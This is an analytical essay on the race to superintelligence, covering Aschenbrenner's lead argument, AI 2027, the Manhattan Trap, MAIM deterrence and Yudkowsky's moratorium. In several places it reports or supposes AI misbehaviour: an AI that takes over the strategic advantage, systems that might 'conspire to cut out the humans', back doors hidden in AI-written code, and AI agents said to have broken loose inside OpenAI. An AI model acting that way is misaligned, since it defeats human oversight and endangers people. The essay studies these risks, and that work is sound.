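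Aschenbrenner would agree that a two-month lead is too short. He also imagines officials looking at ambiguous safety results while China catches up, and he says this situation sounds terrifying. The slower ending resembles his plan, since OpenBrain uses some of its lead to work on safety and still wins.

They disagree about whether people can solve alignment, and know that they have solved it, in the time a lead would provide. Today's developers rely heavily on human raters who reward good behaviour and penalise bad. Aschenbrenner explains why this will fail: a rater cannot tell whether a million lines of code, in a language that the AI invented, contain a hidden back door. He proposes starting with systems only somewhat smarter than people. Humans would check their work with the help of other AI systems that point out suspicious lines. Once people had reason to trust the smarter-than-human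 systems, they would have them work on aligning the next ones.

AI 2027 describes what could happen if people trust an AI system too early. In its scenario, OpenBrain is winning by any measure a defence ministry would use when it hands over its research to Agent-4. The United States seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but the advantage goes to the AI, which is no longer working for the United States. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this possibility, writing that superintelligent systems might "conspire to cut out the humans", but he thinks misalignment is probably not the biggest risk and puts more weight on war and new weapons of mass destruction.

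The case that a national lead makes AI safer depends on how much time alignment needs. Aschenbrenner's examples of caution are delays of three or six months. Kokotajlo's group now wants far longer. In 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway recursions and check that the ban holds. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

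Whether a national lead leaves enough time to make AI safe depends on how much longer alignment takes. A lead can cover a delay of six months. No lead that Aschenbrenner describes would cover a decade, which would require an agreement with the rival or a lead so large that there is hardly a race. Two people can therefore agree that a healthy lead gives more time for safety and still want opposite policies, because they may expect alignment to take different amounts of time.

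Others are more pessimistic than Kokotajlo. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the ending with human extinction the only realistic one and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles". On that view, OpenBrain would most likely waste the months it gains by slowing down, because nobody would know how to use them.

### Would superintelligence be decisive?

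Critics at first attacked the forecast that AGI was close. Kannegieter (2024) wrote in Lawfare that the claim rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The forecast looks much stronger now that employees of the frontier companies are writing that full automation of AI research could be near. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's predictions, finds those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics.

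The premise about military advantage has been harder to test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, defined it as a position sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner uses the phrase. Amodei's "robust military superiority" could mean much less, such as an army that no autocracy would dare to attack. Aschenbrenner's "complete dominance" seems to mean much the same as Bostrom's definition.

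Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence could compress a few decades of military research into a few years, then defeat any state without it as decisively as an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000.

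The comparison with Iraq supports what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, but little more, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If it had been able to destroy an American city in retaliation, a quick victory on the ground would not have decided the outcome. Aschenbrenner knows this and predicts that better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile left. All of this may be possible, but it is a forecast about several separate technologies, and a state relying on it would need nearly all of its rival's missiles to fail on the same day.

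For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the premise, which they say requires that superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence and that its capability jumps very quickly. If capability grew gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger early enough to interfere. AGI that spreads slowly through an economy would probably not give anyone a decisive lead, just as being first with electricity did not let any country conquer the world.

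Specialists in international relations are mostly cautious about what a country would gain from AGI. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects military advantages for the country that develops it but says their exact nature is uncertain. *Superpowers and AGI* (Jacob Stokes, Center for a New American Security, 2026) describes several mechanisms through which AGI might increase or reduce a country's power, and does not assume that AGI automatically leads to dominance. A country could build the best system and still lose influence if, for example, most other countries preferred a rival's cheaper models.

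*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that this is already happening. Chinese companies are often content to be "good enough" and compete on price and speed. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. The piece also argues that AI has no single threshold beyond which a country's advantage is decisive. That may well be true of AI's spread through factories, but it is less clearly true of an intelligence recursion, where the leader might go from roughly human-level systems to far better ones before anyone had deployed either.

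So the premise is doubtful for AGI but a serious possibility for superintelligence reached through sudden recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on that sudden improvement, which would also leave people the least time to notice that something was wrong.

### The lead assumed and the lead measured

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner could point to a Chinese model that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 but had come out more than a year later. The gap has since shrunk. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares benchmark scores and puts the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The Cipher Brief gives a similar figure of two to three months. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where downloadable models in general were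 six to seven months behind.

The table applies Aschenbrenner's six-month safety delay to each of these leads. It assumes that the rival keeps moving at the leader's old pace.

| Lead before the pause | Position after a six-month pause |
|---|---|
| 24 months (Aschenbrenner's healthy lead) | 18 months ahead |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI, cybersecurity) | Level, or one month ahead |
| 3 months (Raschka, general benchmarks) | 3 months behind |
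| 2 months (Aschenbrenner's dangerous case) | 4 months behind |

On these figures, the United States is much closer to the case Aschenbrenner feared than to the one he hoped for. Someone who accepts the rest of his argument could reasonably conclude either that the US government should try much harder to lengthen the lead, by guarding the laboratories and tightening controls on chips, or that a lead is no longer a realistic way to gain time for safety work.

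The figures compare models that the public can use, but laboratories in both countries may hold back better ones. If published models are three months apart, the gap between the systems doing research inside the companies could be longer or shorter. Benchmark scores also don't show how many copies each country has the chips to run. A state with ten times as many automated researchers may increase its lead even if each is no more capable than the rival's.

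The table's assumption about pace may also be wrong. If Chinese laboratories depend on copying published methods or training on the leader's outputs, they would slow down when the leader stopped, and a three-month lead might allow a pause of more than three months. If they have their own ideas and enough chips, they would overtake the leader without slowing down. Benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases while the leader is still advancing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because Beijing wants them to, so a gap at the frontier may not measure their progress toward their own goals.

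A month's lead may also matter more later. If recursive self-improvement compressed ten years of progress into one, a three-month lead at the start would equal two and a half years of progress at today's speed. That could make a short lead decisive in war, but the leader could still pause for only three months, and would have much more capable systems to check in that time.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

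### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman built an argument around this last difficulty in December 2024. They grant that superintelligence would be decisive, and that states understand this and want above all to survive, but argue that anyone who believes these things has strong reasons not to race.

Start with the rival. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has every reason to steal it or stop it. Good spies would let China keep pace, and the lead would disappear. If security were too tight for spies, China might attack the project instead, a prediction that the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction turns into a policy. Katzke and Futerman find three ways in which the United States could race without much risk of war:

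- China has not realised what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The project stays secret. But it would need huge data centres and a great deal of power, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and nobody has any time to spare for safety.

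The last of these is the most serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. A long, obvious lead would give American researchers time for alignment, but it would also make Chinese leaders most desperate. He partly concedes this, writing that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous", and he proposes offering China a deal partly to prevent one. The offer would have to come after China knew it had lost, but early enough that China would still believe it.

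Taiwan makes the timing worse because it manufactures most of the best AI chips. Aschenbrenner compares the situation to finding most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, argues instead that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. That might be true if the danger lies in the period of uncertainty and faster development shortens it, but governments would also have less time to correct a mistake.

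The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is overall, and say only that the danger is greater if superintelligence is decisive than if it is not. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of every great power could also overwhelm those of its owner. This part of the argument is very hard to dispute. They add that a decisive system must also be far ahead of every other AI, which suggests a sudden leap, and that methods of control may fail during one. Aschenbrenner accepts the point about sudden leaps, but says the leader should slow down partway through. That requires a long lead, which again raises the problem of the desperate rival.

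Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of a superintelligence, a few people would command something more powerful than the rest of the country combined. Aschenbrenner wants to entrust it to the government because courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders already keep the world's strongest army in check. But in his chapter on dictatorship, he warns that robot soldiers would obey perfectly and that a ruler who had them would never have to fear a coup. An American president with the same robots would not need officers' consent either. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, and they doubt that anyone could work out how to ensure this in a secret crash programme.

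A defender of the government project can reply that it would be worse for private companies to build superintelligence first, because the obedient army would then belong to a chief executive whom nobody elected. Aschenbrenner also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leading officials. Confirmation would be a real check on who runs the project, but a weak one on what they do afterwards. A single project could also stop American companies from racing each other, which a lead over China does not do.

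### How much trust would holding back need?

Even if both countries would be better off holding back, each might still have reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with made-up values, in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

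Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back then has an expected value of 10p. Racing is worth 2 if China holds back and 1 if it does not, so its expected value is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9. Even a suspicious government might trust China that much, so Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

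The important number in this example is the 2, which makes winning alone hardly better than a race between both, because the winner still faces war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. If it were 9, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the United States would do better to hold back only if it thought China was more likely than not to do the same. At 12, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. The type of game does stay the same, but states with a mild preference would need much better inspections.

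Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He contrasts it with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which worked because both sides kept thousands of warheads and cheating by a few hundred would have changed nothing. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no warheads at all, where the first country to cheat wins everything. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the country that cheats probably loses everything too. They disagree about whether a country that races alone would win or lose, which depends on how likely it is to keep control of what it builds.

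Their hopes for inspection also depend on a superintelligence project being separate from the ordinary economy, in data centres that a satellite could identify. That has become less plausible since 2024, because the companies closest to automating AI research sell their models to the public. An inspector might find that the same data centre is used to serve customers during the day and to design the next model at night.

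### National security and human survival

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) objects that the whole framing of the problem is "securitisation", the term international relations scholars use for presenting something as a threat so grave that it justifies extraordinary measures. Deogin draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states in the twentieth century did so little to remove threats to humanity as a whole. Sears found that people who spoke for humanity kept losing to people who spoke for the nation, and that governments then turned to armies and deterrence.

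Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting that the government will take over superintelligence once officials grasp what it is. Deogin replies that an essay like his helps bring about what it predicts. If enough people in Washington and Beijing read that superintelligence is the ultimate weapon and that the other side will stop at nothing to get it, both governments will prepare accordingly, and each will take the other's preparations as proof that these claims are true.

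Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a nation's interest conflicts with humanity's. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would probably lead to human extinction. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the US government regards Chinese domination as just as bad as extinction, building is the better choice for it, because building carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 per cent chance.

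If only extinction counts, and China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, American restraint cuts the danger to humanity from 10 per cent to 2 per cent (a tenth of 20 per cent). Restraint would be as dangerous as building only if China were five times as likely as the United States to lose control, a 50 per cent chance. Compton, who set the limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb, faced a similar choice and said he would sooner accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending the human race.

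The best reply to Deogin is that few governments would agree, and an appeal protects nobody if leaders ignore it. A president who told voters he had accepted a 20 per cent chance of Chinese domination for the sake of humanity would probably soon lose office, and his successor might build superintelligence anyway. Aschenbrenner would add that Chinese domination might be permanent, so counting only extinction leaves out another outcome that matters to humanity.

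It is hard to tell how far Aschenbrenner's framing has shaped events. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have moved the United States away from the security response he expected. This is some evidence against his claim that a government project is inevitable, though he dated the project to 2027 or 2028. It is also weak evidence against Deogin's argument, since many officials heard Aschenbrenner's story but did not adopt the policy he called for.

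Katzke and Futerman suggest avoiding the choice between nation and humanity by reducing the 20 per cent chance of a Chinese superintelligence. If an agreement with inspections cut that chance to 5 per cent, the same American official would hold back, because building would carry a 10 per cent risk and holding back a 5 per cent risk. This would be so even if the official still thought only of the United States and considered Chinese domination as bad as extinction.

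## The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction

Threatening sabotage is another way to lower the chance that a rival builds superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states make such threats against each other's AI projects. They argue that if governments handle these threats well, nobody will dare to rush to build superintelligence, and the world will have time to approach it more carefully.

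### Why a rival objects either way

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, summarises the central dilemma in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025). A superintelligence endangers its builder's rivals whether the builder keeps control of it or loses it, so the rivals have reason to stop the project however likely each outcome is.

A state can have reason to threaten a rival's superintelligence project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control of the AI. Suppose State A is building superintelligence, and its rival, State B, rates destruction by an uncontrolled AI as a harm of 100 and life at A's mercy as a harm of 80 (all figures here are invented). A hawk in B's government thinks A has a 95 per cent chance of keeping control, so the hawk expects a harm of 81 (95 per cent of 80, plus 5 per cent of 100). An alignment researcher who advises the same government gives A only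 a 10 per cent chance and expects a harm of 98. Both rate the harm of threatening A's project at 30, mostly because the threat might start a war. Even with only a 50 per cent chance of stopping A, the threat would avert a harm of about 40 by the hawk's estimate and 49 by the researcher's, so both would recommend it despite their disagreement about alignment.

The figures are different for an ally of A. If the ally rates life under A's dominance as a harm of only 5, the total harm is about 10 by the hawk's odds and about 90 by the researcher's, so they disagree about whether to make a threat that carries a harm of 30. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that even allies would have good reason for grave concern about a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. They are right, but how grave that concern should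 be depends on the odds. Under the dilemma, a government can ignore the odds only if it fears the builder's dominance about as much as a loss of control.

The hawk may also like the policy less when a rival aims the threat at the hawk's own country. An American who wants to be able to stop a Chinese project must accept that China can stop an American one. An alignment researcher may welcome this as a brake on both countries, but a hawk needs a reason to give up the chance of winning. Hendrycks offered one in an interview with Kevin Frazier of the legal publication Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He said the competition with China had become much closer since people first proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, so the United States could not count on a substantial lead. A hawk who thought better security and tighter chip controls would restore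 a two-year lead could reasonably reject MAIM.

### From espionage to attack

The threats form an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against other things the rival values. The rival has a chance to back down between steps.

Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project it finds threatening, even if no one has attacked that state. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it matters little whether the victim can tell who sabotaged it. A laboratory that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it never learns who would carry it out.

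Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though most such attacks would be preventive in the terms used here. Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defence for aggression, since a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war. Their reply is convincing when a government openly sets out to dominate the world, but weaker when a company automates its research to sell better software and its government merely fails to stop it. A rival might be just as frightened in the second case, but would find it harder to persuade other countries that it had acted in self-defence.

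Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anybody. A state that halts its programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even if they did not make a state halt. If rivals reserve their harshest threats for a recursion, a determined state has some reason to choose a less dangerous method. Protecting its data centres would take money and time away from research. If it refuses all talks while it builds those defences, other states learn what it intends.

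These effects would slow a determined state but not stop it. To stop it, rivals would probably have to threaten something it values more than the project. Such threats are on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep a limited act of sabotage from turning into a war:

- Clear thresholds. States should distinguish destabilising projects, above all a recursion, from ordinary uses of AI, and explain in advance what they would do about each. Otherwise a government might take a small act of sabotage for the opening move of a general attack.
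- Remote data centres. Nuclear planners came to favour "city avoidance", which meant aiming missiles at military bases instead of cities. If AI companies build far from towns, an attack on a data centre need not cut off a hospital's electricity.
- Inspections. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for military preparations. AI inspectors might do something similar inside a data centre without revealing its owner's secrets.
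- Agreed vulnerability. As the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did for missiles, states could leave their AI projects open to attack, so that no one can race behind a shield. They might eventually replace sabotage with joint off-switches.

According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, but the company did not disclose this until the end of July. With inspectors on site, other governments might have known two months earlier. They might also have panicked, so the thresholds need to make clear to inspectors which findings justify a telephone call and which justify an attack.

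Agreed vulnerability is the most awkward of the four. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to guard their models against thieves as part of nonproliferation, but MAIM requires that a rival be able to see into the same companies and damage what they build. A laboratory would therefore need security that stops terrorists but not the Chinese intelligence services. Hendrycks told Frazier that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, make American companies less competitive and leave both countries less sure of what the other was doing. Aschenbrenner wants security that strong. Alignment researchers have a separate reason to worry about weak security, because a thief may run a stolen model with fewer safeguards than its developer used.

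Another problem with the inspections, as MIRI points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that states would use threats to get inspections but need inspections to know when to make a threat.

### The strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues arrive at MAIM partly by rejecting three alternatives. One is a hands-off strategy, whose supporters would let companies release any model without testing whether it could help make weapons, and sell AI chips to anyone who can pay. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the strategy indefensible as a security policy because it would give dangerous skills to terrorists and advanced chips to rivals. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to defend itself in 2026 supports the case for open models, but it is less reassuring about biology, where an engineered virus could spread long before anybody had made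 and distributed a vaccine.

The second alternative is a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers stop work once their models show hazardous abilities such as advanced hacking. Armed forces want many of those abilities, so the test result that should trigger the pause would also be a reason to continue. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," Hendrycks and colleagues write. This is an argument against relying on promises, but it doesn't rule out a moratorium with inspectors and penalties. MAIM is close to such a moratorium, since it aims to stop recursions for now by threatening anyone who begins one.

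The remaining strategy is monopoly, in which one country races to superintelligence and then dictates terms to the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the American version as a desert compound, visible to satellites and dependent on researchers, many of whom are Chinese citizens. China would see the project coming and would be unlikely to wait to find out whether it would lead to American rule over China or accidentally kill its people.

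American officials still talk more like supporters of a race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, discusses the warning by Hendrycks and colleagues alongside a presidential order of November 2025, which describes a race for global technological dominance and likens the task to the Manhattan Project. A government can seek a general lead in technology without planning to monopolise superintelligence, but a nervous rival may not believe that is all it wants.

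### A forecast and a piece of advice

The case against monopoly depends on a forecast that rivals will sabotage a bid for superintelligence. If China would instead complain but do nothing, a race becomes more attractive to Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to keep such threats credible and to take the measures above to make them safer. Someone can accept either the forecast or the advice and reject the other.

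Hendrycks and colleagues start from the forecast that MAIM is the default regime. They say states need only a shared understanding of their situation, not long treaty negotiations, to bring it about. They and Khoja give mostly practical reasons. Frontier data centres are enormous and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Most laboratories have poor security, the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and fixing these problems would slow a project down. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job.

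The paper then recommends steps for governments to maintain the regime, including preparing cyberattacks on data centres. In a closing Q&A, the authors deny advocating attacks and present the paper as a description of how states are likely to behave. But they do recommend preparing attacks, which is a policy with its own costs and dangers even if a government hopes never to carry one out. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the centre's proposals, said in a statement that the paper was "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action".

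By September 2025 the meaning of MAIM had changed. Hendrycks and Khoja now use "unstructured preemption" for what states will do if left to themselves, and keep MAIM for the more orderly regime that governments could make out of it. The change is an improvement, but people arguing about whether MAIM is dangerous may now mean different things by it. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, such as attacks based on poor intelligence. The complaint is fair if states would attack each other's projects anyway, and in that case rules for such attacks can only help. But if states would otherwise leave each other's laboratories alone, a policy of threatening them creates a new danger.

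The historical precedents for the forecast are mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, but the United States never attacked China's nuclear programme, nobody carried out the strikes on the Soviet Union that Bertrand Russell proposed, and North Korea built nuclear weapons without its enemies attacking to stop it. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, if the forecast was right, there were no visible threats or sabotage against AI projects yet, apart from export controls. Hendrycks had partly answered this in the interview with Frazier, where he said that he was describing where the world might be later and that China was not yet talking in these terms. He expected more officials to take superintelligence seriously as AI agents improved.

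That makes the forecast testable. Threats should become more common as it becomes clearer that laboratories are automating their research. If governments still make none after a laboratory has openly begun a recursion, the forecast is wrong. The paper may also affect whether its forecast comes true. Deogin objected that Aschenbrenner's talk of an inevitable race would help to start one, and a Chinese planner who reads that every great power will sabotage its rivals may likewise decide to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept this effect more easily than Aschenbrenner could, because deterrence works only on people who expect the threat.

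### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will eventually attempt a recursion together instead of maintaining the standoff for decades. The states would proceed slowly and under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. A hawk could accept this because no rival would gain a monopoly, and an alignment researcher could accept it because the work would stop whenever something looked wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a less ambitious way to end the standoff, in which MAIM lasts for some years until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. Better inspections would make the standoff safer but would not settle when anyone may build superintelligence.

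The plan does not specify a supervisor. Any state able to sabotage the project would have something like a veto, so the supervisors would have to satisfy at least the United States and China, and probably Russia. The most cautious government would then set the standard, which is good for safety as long as its caution is sincere. But a country with little AI of its own could hold out for a larger share of the benefits while claiming to object on safety grounds. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a state with a weak programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

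Hendrycks and colleagues mention an earlier idea for a joint project, an international consortium sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. They treat it as a variant of the monopoly strategy and say little about it because policymakers have shown less interest, though the outcome they end with looks much like it. MAIM might make governments more interested by removing the option of winning alone, but they would still have to agree on who hosts the computers, who may see the results and who can order a halt.

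They would also have to agree on what counts as safe. Even if control is a continual process, as Hendrycks and colleagues think, somebody has to decide at some point that the recursion may begin. The rivals need a test for that decision, preferably one they choose before either has a system close to passing it. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million is a possible standard, but inspectors would also need a way to estimate a particular system's risk, and two honest teams might reach very different estimates.

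AI would keep improving during the standoff. Hendrycks told Frazier that he did not expect companies to halt voluntarily, and that states would keep competing in robotics, chips and drones. Research in which AI only assists people could also continue, so each year's systems would be better than the last and somewhat closer to the forbidden step. Alignment researchers would gain time and better models to study, but they might get fewer years than they need, since Kokotajlo's group wants about a decade.

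Threats of sabotage could also hinder alignment work. Aschenbrenner and others hope to use large numbers of AI systems to research how to control their successors. A foreign intelligence service would find it hard to distinguish 10,000 automated researchers working on alignment from 10,000 working on speeding up recursive self-improvement, and might recommend sabotage in both cases. Inspectors could tell the two apart more easily than spies, but even they might struggle, because a better understanding of how a model works can help its developers make it more capable.

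MAIM gives governments one incentive to pay for alignment research. A state that wants superintelligence but cannot build it alone has to persuade its rivals that the project is safe. It would need methods that outsiders can check for themselves, which are more convincing than a company's private assurance. But the state could instead spend the same money on hiding its project or protecting it from attack.

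### Yudkowsky's moratorium

Two years before the paper on MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the most pessimistic alignment researchers, proposed using force against data centres. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces, in TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). Countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it was assembling a large cluster of AI chips, even at some risk that the country would respond with nuclear weapons. He added two days later that he did not mean nuclear strikes on data centres, and that he still thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons first made sense.

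Yudkowsky still holds this view. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) proposes gathering the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allowing their use only under international supervision. He imagines North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He argues that the other powers should tell it they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. He wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the force behind a tax law, which hardly anyone faces because everyone knows how to avoid it.

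The proposals have a good deal in common. As MIRI notes, both assume that outsiders can spot dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Both would have states announce beforehand what they will attack, and neither depends on the consent of the country under threat. They differ on most of the details:

| | MAIM | Yudkowsky's moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| What may bring an attack | A bid for dominance, above all a recursion | A large chip cluster outside the agreement |
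| Who may attack | Any rival that feels threatened | Members of the agreement, acting to uphold it |
| What remains legal | Commercial AI and research that AI assists | Training below a ceiling that falls over the years |
| How long it lasts | Some years | Indefinitely; solving safety could take 30 years or more |

Most of these differences follow from what each side expects to happen to whoever builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and he calls it a technology that "can have no true owner". He therefore relies only on the part of the MAIM dilemma about losing control. Governments that believed him would not want to build superintelligence, so force would be necessary only against the few that did not believe him. Hendrycks and colleagues think the builder might keep control and rule the rest, so even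 perfectly informed governments would be tempted to try, and each would have reason to fear the others.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that diplomats should "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", and that China must see that the United States is not seeking an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues build their plan on national interests because they expect governments to act on them whatever anyone advises. Their plan depends less on governments setting those interests aside, and Yudkowsky does not expect governments to adopt his. But MAIM also gives each state a reason to keep its AI as strong as it can without provoking an attack. In Yudkowsky's view, this could lead to AI with a fatal level of capability, since nobody knows exactly where that level is.

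In its reply to the MAIM paper, MIRI tries to join the two views. It agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not remain passive, but would have the threats apply much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centres. Rivals could monitor those stages more easily, but the earlier limit would delay some of the benefits of AI. MIRI wants deterrence to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want it to steer that development away from its most dangerous form.

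Suppose that in 2032 the United States and China agree to begin a slow recursion, with a treaty to share the proceeds and inspectors from both countries, who find nothing wrong with the first generation of AI researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for this outcome. Yudkowsky would probably still want the recursion stopped, because he expects some control methods that work on weaker systems to fail on much stronger ones. He would learn little about the tenth generation from a clean inspection of the first.

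## Whether rivals can see the danger line and act on it

A state that hopes to deter a rival's AI project must foresee the danger, detect its approach, know when to act, be able to stop the project, and convince the rival that it would. In MIRI's April 2025 reply to the MAIM proposal, David Abecassis listed seven such conditions, drawn from studies of ordinary military deterrence. He concluded that MAIM was unlikely to be stable, chiefly because it lacked a clear line that states could monitor.

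Oscar Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on the argument. In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reduced it to three claims about a case in which the United States leads and China objects:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
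3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will work as a forecast. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would fall short of war, since the United States might carry on in better protected data centres. But on these numbers, two confrontations would fail for every three that succeed.

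Security-policy critics of MAIM mostly doubt that states would carry out their threats, or that they could keep the fighting limited if they did. Abecassis, who comes from the alignment side, shares some of those doubts but worries most that states would act too late.

### Foreseeing the danger

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government would have to be very confident it was about to be dominated before it risked a war. When they wrote in 2025, China was only about six months behind and could probably steal a model it failed to build. Delaney later added that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough might catch them unprepared.

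Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and that Americans should assume Chinese analysts understand this as well as they do. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded outlandish in 1930, as this idea may now. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about the analysts, but the analysts would still have to persuade their leaders to attack American property because of a forecast. Delaney stops at 70 per cent partly because the Chinese establishment may continue to find such forecasts hard to take seriously.

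James Fearon, a political scientist, questions whether the fear is justified. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that even a superintelligent adversary could not reliably escape nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at the first attempt, since nobody can rehearse it. The defender could keep adding decoys and, if missile defences became too good, could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon also argues that no machine could predict the direction of an attack if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private.

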